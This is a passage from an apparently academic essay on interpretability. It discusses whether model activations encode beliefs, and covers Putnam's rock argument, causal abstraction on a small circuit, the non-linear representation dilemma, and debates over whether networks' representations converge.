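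The codes that bind words to roles could supply the missing structure, but having that structure isn't the same as having a belief. A model may bind the cities to the same roles when it processes "Paris is north of Rome", "Is Paris north of Rome?" and "Suppose Paris were north of Rome". To find what a model believes, researchers would also need to find what distinguishes accepting a proposition from asking about it or supposing it.

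*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, reports that language models encode true and false statements along a direction in their activations, and that changing the activations along it could make a model treat a false statement as true. This is better evidence about whether a model accepts a statement than a "Paris" feature could provide. Still, the direction might encode what people would generally assert, which for most simple facts is the same as what is true.

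Beliefs also affect many different activities. Researchers could go beyond the earlier tests of edited facts by changing one state and checking whether a model's direct answers, translations and inferences all change to match. Wes Gurnee and coauthors' July 2026 work on verbalizable representations, states whose content a model can put into words, bears on whether many parts of a model use the same state. A state used this way would be less like a firing pin, because its role would not be limited to a single effect. But every part of a model could have access to "Paris" without the model accepting any proposition about the city.

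## Whether a network has one correct reading

Even if a direction meets all of Harding's conditions under one description of a network, another description might fit the network equally well. When researchers say that a network compares two pairs of objects, or binds words to roles, they rely on a mapping from its activations to the states of a simpler system. If researchers with enough ingenuity could build such a mapping from any network to any system, building one would tell them nothing about the network.

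### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers first had this argument about ordinary objects. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. He was arguing against the view that having a mind means running the right program.

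Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical state is never the same twice, so over four seconds it passes through four different states, r1 to r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, like the automaton. With other definitions, it goes through A, A, B, B or any other sequence. John Searle similarly argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the molecules in the wall behind him probably move in some pattern with the same structure as WordStar, a word processor. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer's interpretation.

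Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a system must have the right causal structure to implement an automaton. The rock matches only one sequence of events, but an automaton's rules, such as "if someone presses the button in state A, stay in A", also cover what would have happened otherwise. Chalmers admitted that a rock with a clock and a dial attached could still meet this requirement for very simple automata. He therefore considered automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the physical parts must affect one another as the rules describe.

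Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which every such object implements what an automaton does on one particular input over a limited time. This could still be a problem for someone who thinks running a program produces conscious experience, if experience depends only on what actually happens. It is less of a problem for interpretability, because researchers want to know what a network would do with other inputs.

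### Causal abstraction on a small circuit

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make Chalmers's requirement precise. Their main example is the four-input circuit, in which P is on if the first two inputs match, Q is on if the last two match, and the answer is yes if P and Q are both on or both off.

A simplified version of a network that they built by hand has four neurons in its first layer:

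$$n_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad n_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad n_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad n_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3)$$

Two more neurons compare the pairs, and the output $y$ is their sum:

$$y=\max(0,\ n_1+n_2-n_3-n_4)+\max(0,\ n_3+n_4-n_1-n_2)$$

An output of 0 means yes, and 1 means no. A researcher takes four steps to check whether this network implements the circuit.

1. Group the neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 correspond to P, which counts as on if their activations are equal. Neurons 3 and 4 correspond to Q in the same way. The two later neurons correspond to nothing in the circuit.
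2. Run the network on two inputs, and copy the activations of P's neurons from the second run into the first.
3. Make the matching change in the circuit, by setting P in the first run to its value in the second.
4. Check that the network and the circuit give the same answer.

| Run | Neurons 1 to 4 | P | Q | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | On | Off | 1 (no) | No |
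| Input (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Off | On | 1 (no) | No |
| First input, with P from the second | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Off | Off | 0 (yes) | Yes |

The answer to both original inputs is no, but the swap correctly changes it to yes. For the circuit to be an abstraction of the network, this has to work for every such change. There are 256 ways to choose the two inputs for a swap of P alone. In general, the requirement is

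$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the circuit after the matching intervention, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into the circuit's.

Most groupings fail. Neurons 1 and 3, for example, cannot correspond to P. Their activations are (0, 0) for the input (0, 0, 0, 0), where P is on, and also for (0, 1, 0, 0), where P is off, so no rule could work out P from them.

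Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In the network trained to match pairs of objects, swaps worked well only after a program had rotated the layer's axes. Geiger and colleagues therefore let researchers re-describe the activations with a reversible function, such as a rotation, before grouping them. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if the grouping works after some permitted re-description, so whether a network implements a given algorithm can depend on which re-descriptions are permitted.

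Re-describing a circuit can make an intervention much more complicated. Suppose a circuit contains P and the state R, which is on when P and Q have the same value, but doesn't contain Q. It computes R directly from all four inputs. One can re-describe it as the circuit with P and Q, but to switch P off under that description, the researcher has to change P and also replace the rule for R with one that turns R on when the last two inputs differ. A critic could fairly say that this rebuilds the circuit instead of revealing what it already does.

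### From any network to any algorithm

The test becomes trivial if it allows every reversible re-description. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, a network then implements every algorithm for the task it performs.

1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. This is true of text and digital images.
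2. Different inputs never produce exactly the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's states.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild for large networks. The tiny hand-built network doesn't meet the second, since all its neurons output 0 for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet it, provided their numbers have unlimited precision.

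The theorem is narrower than Putnam's claim, because it covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network. It shows that we can't use this test to determine how a network identifies dog breeds, but it doesn't show that the same network also plays chess.

A re-description can make a network seem to perform a step that it doesn't. Suppose a network has memorised the answers for all 16 inputs to the circuit and never compares the first two values in an input. Each input produces its own activations, so a re-description can turn them into a pair that records whether P is on and which input the network received. For example, the activations for (1, 1, 0, 1) become "on, (1, 1, 0, 1)", and the network's answer is no.

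Now a researcher switches P off. The result, "off, (1, 1, 0, 1)", never occurs in a normal run, so the re-description can translate it back into any unused activations that make the network output yes, as the circuit predicts. The same method works for the other 15 inputs, so every swap of P succeeds even though the re-description does the comparing and the network never computes P.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a program could find such re-descriptions. They trained a three-layer network on the task of matching pairs of objects, and compared groups of whole neurons, rotations, and a separate reversible neural network that could re-describe the activations in much more complicated ways. With rotations, scores on the swap test for the two sameness relations fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the trained network stored this information. With the reversible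 network, the scores were nearly perfect in all three layers.

The most powerful re-descriptions also scored over 80% on an untrained version of the network with random weights. In the original study, rotations alone had not improved the scores of small untrained networks. However, no re-description scored much above 50% for an algorithm that keeps a copy of the first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small, because the layer does seem to encode that object.

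They also tested the Pythia language models. After a text like "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", the model should continue with "Anna". The algorithm for this task has one internal state, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with smaller models too. The alignment was perfect for models of every size when their weights were random.

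The theorem doesn't cover those random models, because they don't meet the fifth assumption. The re-description must have supplied the ability to do the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps of training, the scores for rotations roughly followed the model's own performance, but an eight-layer re-description scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

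Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, might miss information that a network encodes non-linearly. But if they allow any mapping, they learn nothing from finding an algorithm in the network.

### Restricting the mapping

Linear mappings are convenient because they are easy to train and reverse. A more principled reason to prefer them is that, like linear probes, they pick out information that the next layer can read in one step. But networks have many layers, and some can use information that takes several steps to read. The small recurrent networks with an onion code could decode it themselves, so it would be arbitrary to deny that they encoded the letters.

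Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that needed a non-linear mapping for one of its causal variables. This makes linearity a reasonable working assumption, but not a criterion for what counts as encoding. Even linear mappings may be too permissive, since in some of Sutter and colleagues' tests they scored higher than the network's own accuracy. They also don't guarantee a single reading. In the matching task, both an algorithm with P and Q and one with P alone fit the network under rotations. These are compatible, because the second only leaves out a detail of the first. But Sutter and colleagues cite 2025 work by Maxime Méloux and coauthors, who found that several different algorithms can fit the same network.

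Researchers could instead prefer the simplest mapping that works well. This would correctly favour the trained Pythia model over the random one, which needed a much more complicated mapping. But nobody has a principled way to trade simplicity against accuracy. It isn't obvious whether a rotation that scores 95% is better evidence than an eight-layer mapping that scores 100%. Researchers had the same dispute about probes and never settled it. They can at least try each mapping on an untrained copy of the network, much as Hewitt and Liang tested probes on random labels. If a mapping does equally well there, its success is weak evidence about what the network learned.

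Geiger and colleagues give a reason to favour simple algorithms beyond their being easier to understand. There is evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn in ways that compress their experience. If so, a simple, general algorithm is more likely to be the one a network has learned. But simplicity depends on the terms used to describe the network. The Othello network's encoding of the board looked complicated when researchers described discs as black or white, and simple when they used "mine" and "yours".

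The best restriction is that a mapping should generalise to new kinds of input. A mapping that works like a lookup table for 16 inputs gives no output for a seventeenth. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored low. Their mappings had generalised to new sentences in the main tests, so whether a mapping generalises depends on how different the new inputs are.

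Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can match pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child has learned the algorithm with P and Q and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also be able to match pairs of arrows. A child who can't may have a state that represents "same face", but not one that represents sameness in general. Jing Huang and coauthors found similar evidence in language models in 2025, when locating such internal states helped them predict how models would do on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with a price in a different currency.

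This restriction makes mappings more likely to fail, but it is principled because a mapping has to predict things that nobody used to build it. It still doesn't guarantee a unique reading. The circuit with P and Q and the circuit with P and R give the same answer for all 16 inputs, so to choose between them we would have to look at something else, such as how the network changes with further training.

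Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and its strange consequence that such a network implements every algorithm for its task. They point out that each mapping provides a way to control the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains much, since we usually want to predict how a system will behave in new situations or after more training. On their view, one reading can be better than another for a given purpose, and no reading has to be best for all purposes. This concedes something to Searle, because the researcher chooses the purpose, though that choice doesn't determine whether a mapping predicts what the network does next.

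### Meaning as a pattern of similarities

A network's meaning might instead depend on which of its activations resemble one another, regardless of which neurons carry them. Paul Churchland developed this idea, known as state-space semantics, from the 1980s onwards. He treated a concept as a position or region in the space of possible activations, and thought its content depends on its distances from other concepts. For example, "dog" would be close to "wolf" and far from "teapot".

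Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in the 1990s that we can't compare positions in two spaces unless we know which axes correspond. Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, and even if both have 50, the third neuron in one needn't do the same job as the third in the other. We could match the axes by what they represent, such as size with size, but then we would be assuming the sameness of content that the theory was supposed to explain.

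Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) that we can compare two networks by the distances between activations within each, without matching any axes.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Irish setter | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Black spaniel | (3, 0) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Red fox | (0, 4) | (5, 1, 1) |

In both networks, the setter is 3 from the spaniel and 4 from the fox, and the spaniel is 5 from the fox, even though the networks have different numbers of neurons. Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify colours, varying the input format and the number of neurons in the middle layer, and found that the distances in different networks were often highly correlated.

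This is a good way to compare networks, but it doesn't explain what their states are about. Three towns that are 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart would have the same pattern of distances. A pattern may not even distinguish the items in it. In the earlier code for these animals, (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), every pair is the same distance apart, so swapping "fox" and "setter" would leave the pattern unchanged. Larger and less regular patterns usually avoid this symmetry, but they still consist only of distances.

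Laakso and Cottrell's method also requires giving both networks the same inputs and recording the activations each input produces. In the example, the position (0, 0) is paired with setters because a photograph of a setter produced it. A theory of content would still have to explain why that connection matters, and would probably need to appeal to causes or functions.

Distances can also differ between networks that do the same thing, because if one network stretches its activations, its later weights can undo the stretch. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Plato to Aristotle*, using simple autoencoders, which compress an input and then rebuild it. Without a penalty on large weights during training, none of the 48 pairs of autoencoders in each test met the chosen standard for agreement, however much training data they had. With a penalty, pairs agreed reliably once they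 had at least 4,096 training examples. If distances fixed content, such a penalty could change what a network's states meant without changing what the network did.

### Whether networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and coauthors proposed that as networks become more capable, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, researchers might not have to choose among many patterns of similarity.

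Much of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the 10 other images that a vision model encoded most similarly, and for its caption, the 10 other captions that a language model encoded most similarly. The score was the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. More capable language models tended to share more neighbours with vision models. Scores also tended to rise with capability on measures that compare the similarities among all the inputs at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA).

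Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can get higher scores even if they have nothing in common. Wider layers raise the similarity that CKA finds by chance. Deeper models have more layers to compare, which matters because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recalculated the best match many times, and found a threshold $c$ that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded. For a score $s$ with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

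$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-c}{1-c}\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40. Both have a corrected score of 0.25, so the apparent improvement came entirely from size.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, much of the reported convergence disappeared. The correlation between similarity and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by CKA, but stayed at about 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks come to agree on which inputs are close to each other but not on how far apart they are.

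The agreement about neighbours may also be fairly coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger collections. The vision and language models had 13.5% of their neighbours in common with 1,024 captioned images, but only 0.8% with 15 million. Both models may pick the same car from a small collection because it is the only one. When there are many cars, the vision model can find one in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

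Shi and colleagues think that the measures cause some of these disagreements. The 10 nearest neighbours among 15 million images are much closer than the 10 nearest among 1,024, so the larger test requires finer agreement. This explains at least part of the drop, but it is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the agreement is coarse.

Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend. Its threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the layers that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared middle layers or last layers instead of searching for the best match, the trends kept their direction after the correction in all four families they studied. But two of the families had only three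 models each, and in another, a different way of rescaling the activations reversed the trend. Global convergence is still possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

Even complete convergence wouldn't show what the networks' states mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that measures of convergence can't solve the disjunction problem. Two classifiers could agree perfectly while both responding to dimly lit horses as they do to dogs, and their agreement wouldn't tell us whether that response is a mistake or the state means "dog or dimly lit horse".

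Convergence could still help researchers choose between mappings. If the same simple mapping works on many networks that different groups trained separately, it is less likely to depend on the quirks of one network. That would be a reason to trust the structure it reveals, even if researchers don't yet know what that structure is about.
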